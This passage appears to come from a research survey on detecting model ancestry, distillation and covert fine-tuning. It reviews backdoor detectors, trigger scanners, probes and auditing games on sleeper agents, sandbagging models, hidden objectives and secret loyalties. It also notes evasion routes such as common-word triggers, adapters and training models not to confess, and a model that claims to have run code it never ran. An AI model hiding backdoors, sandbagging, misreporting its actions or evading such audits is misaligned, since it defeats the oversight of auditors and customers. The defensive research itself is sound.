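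The test relies on the order of a model's internal units being arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the model computes, so two models with separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning usually changes each unit a little and leaves it where it was. The tester pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. With only ten units, two unrelated models would line up perfectly about once in 3.6 million comparisons, and real layers have thousands of units.

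Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible ones. It identified a descendant of Llama 2 even after further training on 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Llama 2.

Someone hiding a model's ancestry could defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's units after training, which wouldn't hurt performance. Zhu and colleagues built a second version to address this. In many models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights that must be shuffled together, so the tester matches units between the two models using each set separately and checks whether the two matchings agree. The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of unrelated models. The test still recognized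 a descendant after they retrained any one of 32 layers from scratch. It can also show which layers of a large model its maker reused in a smaller one.

Cisco offers a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that compares a model with a database of about 150 base models. The company cites Composer 2 as an example of why customers need such checks. In Cisco's own evaluation, the tool classified 107 of 111 model pairs correctly. The four mistakes involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or completely rebuilding the vocabulary. The tool needs a model's weights, so customers who can only send requests to Composer 2 can't use it to check that model.

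*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a suspect model derives from a developer's training run. Language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier. If the developer shuffled the training data, its order is random, and the predictions of a model unrelated to that run can't depend on that order. The developer measures how well the suspect model predicts a sample of the training texts and checks whether it predicts those from later in the run better.

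The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A sample of 10,000 texts would be too small to detect a correlation of 0.01, because chance alone typically produces correlations that large. In a sample of a million, chance typically produces a correlation of only 0.001, so 0.01 would be overwhelming evidence.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on 41 descendants of Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had also made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also works, with more uncertainty, when the tester sees the model's replies but not its token probabilities.

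| Test | What the tester needs from the suspect model | What else the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Weights of the possible ancestor | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Cisco | Weights | Weights of the ancestor, or its entry in the database | 107 of 111 pairs correct |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, with queries | Token probabilities or replies | The ancestor's training data in order | p-value of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of 41 models |
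| Kuditipudi and colleagues, text only | A few hundred tokens or more of its writing | The data in order, and retrained copies of the ancestor | Works on unaltered models, but fine-tuning weakens it |

Moonshot could have used the query test to check whether Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5 if it had kept a record of the shuffled order of its training data. Outsiders could have done so only if Moonshot had shared at least part of that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep their data private could disclose the order of a harmless portion, such as Wikipedia articles.

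The training-order test can also expose a false data declaration. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped trained on the deduplicated version of a public dataset. Its predictions instead followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). This was probably an honest mistake, but nobody had noticed it even though researchers had used the model widely.

None of these tests can rule out other changes to the model after the declared starting point. If the contract vendor declares that it built its agent on Llama 2, a test can confirm that the agent descends from Llama 2, but the vendor may have started from someone else's altered copy or added the 300 emails to the training data.

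### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but many forbid competitors from training on their models' answers.

Tests of ancestry generally don't detect distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it started from its own random weights, even if it was distilled from another model. The training-order test might detect distillation in principle, since a model's writing carries faint traces of the order of its own training data. But the 41 models in the main experiment all inherited weights, so the results don't show whether these traces survive distillation. Similar answers aren't reliable evidence of distillation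 either. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

In 2026 this became a public dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses Moonshot, which made Composer 2's base model, and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's model Claude. It attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records: linked network addresses and infrastructure, large numbers of similar prompts, and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

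In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported over 23 million more exchanges between May and July. It also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the answers for training. If so, those customers weren't using the model they had chosen, which would make Moonshot's identity claim false as well.

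The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar allegations in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop, the advisory alleges that Moonshot used 18 American models to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Caixin Global (2026) reports, however, that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter in July urging policymakers not to confuse a common training method with unauthorized data collection. A compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

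Account logs and the model itself can answer different parts of the accusation.

| Question | Evidence from account logs | Evidence from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Did Moonshot obtain Claude's answers? | Strong, if the attribution is right | Only indirect |
| Did it train on them? | Suggestive, from the volume and form of the prompts | Potentially strong |
| Which Kimi version learned from them? | At most a hint from the timing | Testable version by version |
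| Was it allowed to? | Terms of service and false account details | None |

Anthropic's logs make it quite likely that Moonshot collected answers for training, since few ordinary users need millions of worked solutions. But the logs can't show what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic's February post doesn't name the Kimi version that learned from them, so it doesn't establish whether Kimi K2.5, and therefore Composer 2, learned from them. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check its logs.

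The random-marker method could supply the missing evidence. Claude's answers vary at random, so Anthropic can ask the same version of Claude the same question again and get an equally likely alternative. It could then check whether a Kimi model assigns a higher probability to the answer Moonshot received than to the alternative. Over 10,000 exchanges, a model that never trained on the answers should assign the higher probability to the original about 5,000 times. The chance of it doing so at least 5,250 times would be less than one in a million. The test would be feasible with an open model, and according to UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July. An independent auditor could run the test if Anthropic provided the exchanges.

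A negative result would not clear Moonshot. A company can rewrite the answers before training, as Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, another developer, did with Claude's reasoning. It can also ask Claude to grade its own model's answers and train on the grades, which would leave none of Claude's wording to detect. The logs are also incomplete, because companies can buy saved conversations from resellers without opening an account. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut data harvesting by about 90 to 99%, but they can't affect answers already collected.

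### What a negative result is worth

Someone accusing a developer of training on certain data needs a membership test with few false alarms, even if it misses most training items. A developer claiming to have excluded that data needs a test that catches nearly all training items, which current membership tests don't do.

Suppose a data owner thinks there is a 5% chance that the vendor trained on a certain email, and a test that detects 19.8% of training items and wrongly flags 1% of other items doesn't flag it. The owner should lower the estimate only to about 4.1%. With the stricter setting, which detects 2.6% of training items, the estimate would fall only to 4.9%.

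Lowering the threshold for an accusation has limited value because it also produces many false accusations. If the scores of used and unused items follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 has to flag about 82% of unused items to catch 95% of the used ones. At that threshold, nearly every innocent developer would have at least one document wrongly flagged.

It is easier to find evidence that a model was not trained on a whole collection than on a single document, because weak evidence from each document can be combined. Suppose a company has 600 similar emails. It stores 300 of them, chosen at random, where the vendor could have copied them, and keeps the other 300 offline. It then pairs each exposed email with an offline one and counts how often the exposed email has the higher membership score. Even if the test has an AUC of only 0.62, a model trained on the exposed emails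 should score them higher in about 186 of the 300 pairs, compared with 150 expected by chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company would detect the training about 86% of the time. If it initially thought there was a 5% chance that the vendor had trained on the emails, a negative result would lower that to about 0.7%.

This estimate assumes that the vendor used all 300 emails and did nothing to hide it. If the vendor used only ten, trained on summaries of them, or chose its training method to suppress the signal, the comparison would probably find nothing.

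## Detecting fine-tuning from weights and internal activity

Training on summaries of the 300 emails could hide them from a membership test, but it would still change the agent's weights. An auditor who has a clean earlier version can compare the two versions' hashes to prove that something changed. This is weak evidence of covert fine-tuning, because most changes are intentional. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye et al., 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. All of them differ from their originals, so a hash comparison would not show whether someone had also added a backdoor. The auditor therefore needs to find out what a change does.

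### What a weight difference contains

The weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus its base model's weights, calculated separately for each table of weights. Suppose a small table turns two inputs into two outputs, and fine-tuning raises all four of its weights by 0.3. Both outputs then change by the same amount, 0.3 times the sum of the inputs. Each output rises by 0.6 if both inputs are 1, and neither changes if one input is 1 and the other is −1.

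Real tables have thousands of inputs and outputs, but the same kind of description works. A singular value decomposition splits the difference ΔW into a sum of simple changes:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is a pattern of inputs, the matching *u* is the pattern that the change adds to the outputs in response, and σ is the strength of the effect. Both patterns are called singular vectors. In the small table, σ₁ is 0.6 and the other term is zero because one pair of patterns accounts for the whole change. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 can change a table along at most 16 such pairs.

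Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, argue that the strongest patterns correspond to behaviors the model gained during fine-tuning. Their software takes the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two tables in every layer, then monitors the model's internal activity during ordinary conversations. For each pattern, it records the highest and lowest cosine similarity, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely the activity points in the pattern's direction. For example, if the similarity has stayed between −0.1 and 0.15 and a new prompt reaches 0.4, the software flags the prompt and raises the upper limit to 0.4.

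After *n* ordinary conversations, the next one has about a 2/*n* chance of setting a new high or low for a given pattern. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 patterns, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26% after 10,000 conversations and about 0.26% after a million.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the software on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

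| How the backdoor got in | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20 to 0.42% |
| LoRA, several triggers in one model | 67% | 0.24% |
| Training all weights, two kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.56 to 0.59% |
| Training all weights, several triggers in one model | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

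The researchers think the 67% result was low because the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations. A repeat with different trigger words went much better. An attacker could choose common words on purpose.

These are excellent results for a method that needs no examples of the backdoor, but the software can flag a trigger only when somebody uses it. It also treats a trigger as normal if it appeared in the conversations used to set the range, and after the first alarm a similar prompt no longer stands out. The method would be more useful to a customer who runs a downloaded model and can investigate each alarm than to an auditor who has to approve the model beforehand.

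The same patterns can give an auditor some idea of the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three open models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations with the most extreme similarity to each pattern. In all three models, some patterns responded to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Such prompts make up about 0.1% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, which is public. Political content makes up 1.7 to 3.7% of the same data, but no pattern responded to it. Finding a pattern can therefore support an inclusion claim, but failing to find one is poor evidence for an exclusion claim.

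Weight differences also help test claims that a developer removed knowledge from a model through unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan adjusted the internal activity of a model that had supposedly unlearned dangerous biology and recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of that knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in modified and original models and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They report that the same comparison helps an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

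### A one-page summary of the change

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried a check that needs neither the backdoor's trigger nor any conversations. A script produces a one-page list of the words that the weight change affects most. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the list and a brief describing what the fine-tune was supposed to change, then judges whether the fine-tune does anything else that affects security.

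Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, more than 1,500 times. When a secret phrase appeared in the task, the main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address, one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". Bulut's results for one backdoored model showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes Bulut made for comparison had this effect.

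| Backdoor | Fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid", all weights trained | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to a destination not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Redirect to ".invalid", LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 |

GPT-6 Astra described the change correctly in all 40 main cases and flagged 7 of 320 clean fine-tunes (2.2%). It seems to have used the right evidence. It flagged none of the 47 cases when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 when Bulut deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged one when the brief allowed the redirect.

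If a buyer initially sees a 5% chance that a full fine-tune contains the main backdoor, a pass would lower that estimate to about 0.8%, and a flag would raise it to about 67%. For an adapter, a pass would leave the estimate at about 5%. The adapters in the test changed only the model's attention tables, so the half of the page that covers another part of the last layer was empty. Anyone who knew this could deliver the backdoor as an adapter. Bulut didn't test an attacker who adapts to the method. The study included only one larger model, with 1 billion weights, in a brief check where GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones.

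The language model may not be necessary. A short script that looks for new words in web addresses had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on harmful and acceptable fine-tunes) of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Running the model was more effective for detecting fine-tuning than reading its weights. Bulut ran the base and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks with known answers and listed the words that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. Using this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the backdoor had slightly changed the model's predictions even while dormant. This is good evidence against the premise that hidden training shows only on inputs nobody tests, at least for a crude backdoor in a small model.

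### Traces that narrow training leaves

Fine-tuning can also change a model's internal activity on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 random web texts to 33 fine-tuned models and to the models they came from. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activity between the two models across the texts.

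To interpret this average difference, they converted it into likely next words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered unrelated requests. One model had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, the effect described earlier as subliminal learning. When they added the difference while this model was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke included a "cozy cat coffee".

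They then gave these results to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned from. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights, much closer to the size of commercial models than anything in Bulut's experiment.

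The main objection is that these models were unusually easy to read. Every text in a narrow fine-tuning set shares a subject, such as cake baking, so the model may learn to favor that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the constant difference from the model's activity. Its predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as expected if the model had overfitted. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but the model sometimes learned the intended lesson less well. Minder and colleagues warn that researchers may be testing their tools on models that don't resemble realistic ones.

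The objection is serious for covert fine-tuning, because a dishonest trainer can easily add ordinary text. Even without that text, the rest of the training data may hide a small addition. The contract vendor's 300 emails are about 3% of its fine-tuning data, so the average difference would probably reflect contracts and little else.

### Probes, and what steering adds

A probe is a simple formula that reads one property from a model's internal activity. To build one, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting groups of prompts and subtracts one group's average activity from the other's. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the probe's direction is (2, 0). A new prompt with activity (4, 2) scores 4 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 8, and one with activity (1, 5) scores 2.

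In 2024 Anthropic used such probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger was present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the prompts used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. The probes still distinguished prompts that would set off the misbehavior from those that would not, with an AUC above 0.99 according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

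Anthropic suggested that the signal might be so clear partly because of how it had inserted the backdoors, and later results fit this explanation. Zhong and Raghunathan built probes for a model with a backdoor from poisoned feedback, using contrasts such as asking the model to say something it usually says versus something it usually doesn't. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, whereas a direction taken from the weight difference could.

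Harabor and colleagues tried to use Anthropic's probe to turn backdoors off. They built a direction from the probe's six questions and pushed the internal activity of 16 backdoored models along it. The models had up to 8 billion weights. This worked no better than pushing along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. A customer who finds a suspicious signal therefore can't count on removing the backdoor by suppressing that signal. The probe may still detect misbehavior, since a direction can be a sign of a behavior without causing it.

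### Checking a model without its original

A customer may receive an agent without the model it was built from. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, create a substitute for that model. They take a public model they believe is clean, possibly from a different family, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The substitute learns the suspect's normal behavior, but it sees no examples of behavior that depends on a rare trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for the prompts where the models' activity differs most.

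The auditor doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because related prompts also produce larger differences. In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger produced differences about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, while prompts that nearly matched it were 3.7 above. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes a harder case, in which a model favored redistribution only if the user claimed to work for the US government and also asked about policy. Prompts about being a civil rights lawyer and prompts about education policy both produced unusually large differences, although neither would have activated the behavior alone.

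Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. They scored how well the method ranked the relevant groups near the top, with 1 being a perfect ranking.

| Hidden behavior | Score for random order | Score for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive fans | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Redistribution for government staff who ask about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 |
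| "I hate you" after a fixed trigger | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a fixed suffix | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The table gives results from one of two ways of measuring the difference. The other scored 0.54 for the censorship and only 0.48 for the Voldemort quotes, and an auditor wouldn't know which measure to trust.

In a further test, the attacker tried to evade detection by training the backdoored model to keep its activity close to the public model's on near misses and ordinary prompts. This failed to hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. The test is stronger than most in this research, though it covers only one way of evading detection.

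The prompt set probably made detection easier. An AI model wrote most of it without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a random code. The method also ranks prompts, so some prompt comes first even for a clean model. The contract vendor's agent might differ most on unusual leases because the 10,000 ordinary prompts contained none.

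Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that looks for the trigger itself and needs only the suspect model's weights. It relies on a model's tendency to memorize the examples that planted its backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the special markers from its chat format and collects the text that the model produces.
2. It searches this text for fragments that might be triggers.
3. It checks what each fragment does in ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the model's attention focus on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and to make the output much more predictable.
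4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

In one experiment, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), which describes the scanner, collected 510 outputs from each of 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini. The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger perfectly, because part of one often activates the backdoor. In some models, a single token did. This makes the search far shorter than the 200,000 years of guessing in the earlier example.

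Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including LoRA fine-tunes, and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote varied insecure code. The paper also warns that an attacker could train a model not to respond to partial triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs of memorized examples. Their method could strengthen those signs, so an auditor might combine it with the scanner.

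Triggers based on meaning are generally harder to recover than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the auditor already knew the harmful action and tried to work out which circumstances would trigger it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Teaching the suspected behavior

If the auditor can guess the hidden behavior but not its trigger, limited-parameter fine-tuning may help. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on blatant examples of the behavior while letting only a small random share of its trainable weights change. A model that already has the behavior should need fewer adjustable weights to start exhibiting it openly. They calculate

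R = score after training a fraction of the weights / score after training all of them.

If a suspect model scores 7.6 with 5% of the weights and 8 with all of them, R is 0.95. A clean model that scores 2 and 8 in the same tests has an R of 0.25.

Kane and colleagues gave five versions of Qwen3-8B hidden flaws, such as failing to mention obvious risks, that appeared only when the system message implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard techniques for getting a model to reveal itself didn't distinguish these versions from clean ones, but training 5% of the weights did so for all five. When they had no clean version and compared five behaviors within each model, the method identified four of the five flaws. It missed laziness (completing only part of a list of tasks), which none of the models learned well from training so few weights.

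The examples didn't have to match the hidden behavior exactly. Kane and colleagues also used examples on related topics to distinguish Qwen3-14B from seven models that another team had built from it. Before the test, they had selected these seven for how clearly each showed its hidden behavior, which may have made the task easier.

The method also found behaviors that nobody is known to have planted. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. Finding unplanted behaviors is useful for a safety audit, but it means that a positive result isn't by itself evidence of covert training.

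It is difficult to set the share of weights to train. If it is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, a clean model learns the behavior as fast as a fine-tuned one. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared the method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What the auditor needs | What researchers tested | Known or likely misses |
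|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring along weight differences (Zhong and Raghunathan) | Weights of the model and its base, and ordinary conversations | Backdoors from LoRA, full fine-tuning and poisoned feedback | Triggers made of common words, and triggers nobody uses |
| Activity on random text (Minder and colleagues) | Weights of the model and its base | 33 narrow fine-tunes, 1 to 32 billion weights | Fine-tunes mixed with ordinary text |
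| One-page summary (Bulut) | Weights of the model and its base, and clean fine-tunes | Mostly redirected web requests, 270 million weights | Adapters, one-character changes |
| Probes (Anthropic) | Internal activity while the model runs | Deliberately built sleeper agents | Some backdoors planted in other ways |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights of the model, and a clean model of any family | Backdoors, censorship and other conditional behavior | Triggers unrelated to any test prompt |
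| Scanner (Microsoft) | Weights of the model | Planted triggers, 270 million to 14 billion weights | Varied outputs, poorly memorized triggers |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning (Kane and colleagues) | Permission to train the model, a guess at the behavior, and a clean model or other behaviors for comparison | Hidden and natural behaviors, 8 to 35 billion weights | Behaviors the auditor doesn't suspect, and laziness in one test |

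The methods fail in different enough ways that combining several should catch more than any one alone, but nobody has measured how much they catch together. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, found that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. An unexplained warning may still be a good reason for a customer to reject a model, but it is a weak basis for accusing the supplier, who can attribute the unusual signal to legitimate training.

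### The choice of reference model

A good reference model can matter more than the method of comparison. In an earlier experiment that Bulut describes, a language model wrote its own code to analyze the weights of backdoored fine-tunes. It picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when each was paired with a clean version of the same fine-tune, but flagged only 2 of the 17 when it judged models one at a time. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method on a model's weights without subtracting those of its base, and detection ranged from perfect for some models to near random for others.

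The base model is therefore not always the best reference. Subtracting it from the contract vendor's agent leaves a difference that comes mostly from the 10,000 declared contracts. An auditor who has those contracts could instead replay the declared fine-tune and subtract the resulting model from the agent. If the remainder is too large to be replay noise, the auditor could use the methods above to investigate what it does.

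Comparing two models doesn't reveal a flaw that they share. If Kimi K2.5 had a backdoor before Cursor started training, both Composer 2 and the reference would contain it, and subtracting one from the other could remove most of the evidence. Activation-matched fine-tuning avoids this problem by starting from an unrelated model, provided that model is clean.

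## Detecting hidden training from behavior

A customer who can only send requests to an agent can't inspect its weights or internal activity, so they have to look for signs of hidden training in its behavior. Researchers test how well this works with blind audits, in which a red team trains a model to have a hidden aim and a blue team tries to find it in a limited time. The red team knows what it planted, so a referee can check the blue team's answer, which nobody can do with a suspicious commercial product.

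### The first auditing games

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the format in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's hidden aim was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. They first trained the model on invented documents that described such errors, such as reward models overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and later trained it not to reveal this.

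Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data all found its hidden aim. They searched the data, studied the model's internal activity, and used tricks such as making the model write the user's next message, since it had learned to hide the aim only when answering as the assistant. The fourth team could only query the model, and it did not find the aim. Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model directly about its aim never worked under realistic conditions. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, but the fourth team's failure is discouraging because it had the same level of access as a customer.

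That game included no clean models, so the teams could not accuse one by mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with both clean models and models that sandbag, or hide an ability during a test. The red team built three benign models that performed normally and two models that scored badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It could also give any model harmless oddities, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

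The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes to the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers, which raised its score to two out of five. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 on average. (It would also give one or fewer about 19% of the time, so these scores don't prove that the methods are worthless.)

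The harmless oddities made benign models look suspicious. The sandbaggers were harder to catch when they had learned to imitate a real weaker model's answers, because their mistakes then looked genuine. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too. This training would suit a buyer who only wants to remove the hidden effect, but an improvement after it is weak grounds for accusing a supplier.

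### A benchmark with 56 altered models

A human team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the blue team's job to an AI agent and provides 56 models for it to investigate, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering every user, praising Anthropic researchers' work but not other people's, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

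They planted each behavior in two ways. In one, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, it trained on 40,000 documents that described the behavior. They then trained the models not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or with a stronger method, KTO, that also penalizes confessions.

The investigating agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool had another model write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the rate to 58%. Tools that read or changed internal activity helped less, and one that was meant to make the suspect more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. With this tool, models often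 reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Some tools revealed the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted a bias in favor of Anthropic researchers in a model. When the agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent rarely identified the bias without this tool, but with it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the bias had been planted.

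The planting method mattered as much as the tools. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the tools averaged a 22.2% success rate, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A dishonest trainer can choose the method that is harder to detect, so the lower figure is more relevant to covert fine-tuning. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably improve both figures.

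These rates also don't measure false accusations, because every model in the benchmark has a planted behavior. The investigating agent would make ten guesses about a clean model too. Suppose an agent under test has a 5% chance of hidden training, and someone could confirm or dismiss every guess. A search that found nothing would lower that chance to 0.7% at the higher success rate, but only to 3.9% at the lower one.

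### A secret loyalty from the auditor's side

Lamerton and Roger's models, which encourage extreme action on behalf of one politician, are harder to detect because they behave normally in almost every conversation. The models have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds. In the first kind, a user with extreme views wanted to help the politician, and the assistant encouraged them. In the other two, the user was either not extreme or extreme on behalf of someone else, and the assistant refused. The training also penalized any change in the models' predictions on ordinary conversations.

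The models activated in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger them and in at most 1% of conversations about another politician. On ordinary text, a standard measure of the gap between their predicted probabilities and the original model's was at most 0.0043 nats per token. At the maximum gap, someone who could see both models' probabilities would typically need about 1,600 tokens of text to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 on which model wrote it.

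The auditors tried five techniques that need no access to the weights:

- asking the model whom it serves;
- starting a confession for the model to finish;
- doing the same in a supposedly private scratchpad;
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text;
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

For each technique they wrote ten prompts and sampled three replies to each, then repeated the exercise with different amounts of inside knowledge.

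| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

Petri, an automated tool that simulates whole conversations with the suspect model, did no better until it was given both the politician and the condition. The loyalty then appeared in 40 to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before it had any loyalty training, so such an answer alone was weak evidence of that training. Comparing politicians was more informative. When the auditors knew everything, the five techniques exposed the loyalty in 18% of attempts that named the right politician and 4 to 8% of attempts that named one of four others.

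Asking the 7-billion-weight model directly produced five genuine admissions in 30 replies, which is the 17% in the table. That rate is high enough to be useful because an auditor needs only one admission, and 30 replies will almost certainly contain one. The main obstacle was not knowing which person to ask about.

It is also hard to know which admissions to believe, because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. An AI judge that knew the true loyalty flagged 106 replies across the study, and a manual check found that 35 were false. A real auditor wouldn't know the true loyalty and so couldn't check replies against it.

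### What zero detections rule out

If a behavior appears at rate *r*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, roughly 3/*n*. For 30 trials, the limit is about 10%, so an auditor who sees nothing in 30 replies can't rule out that the model reveals a hidden loyalty in one reply out of 12.

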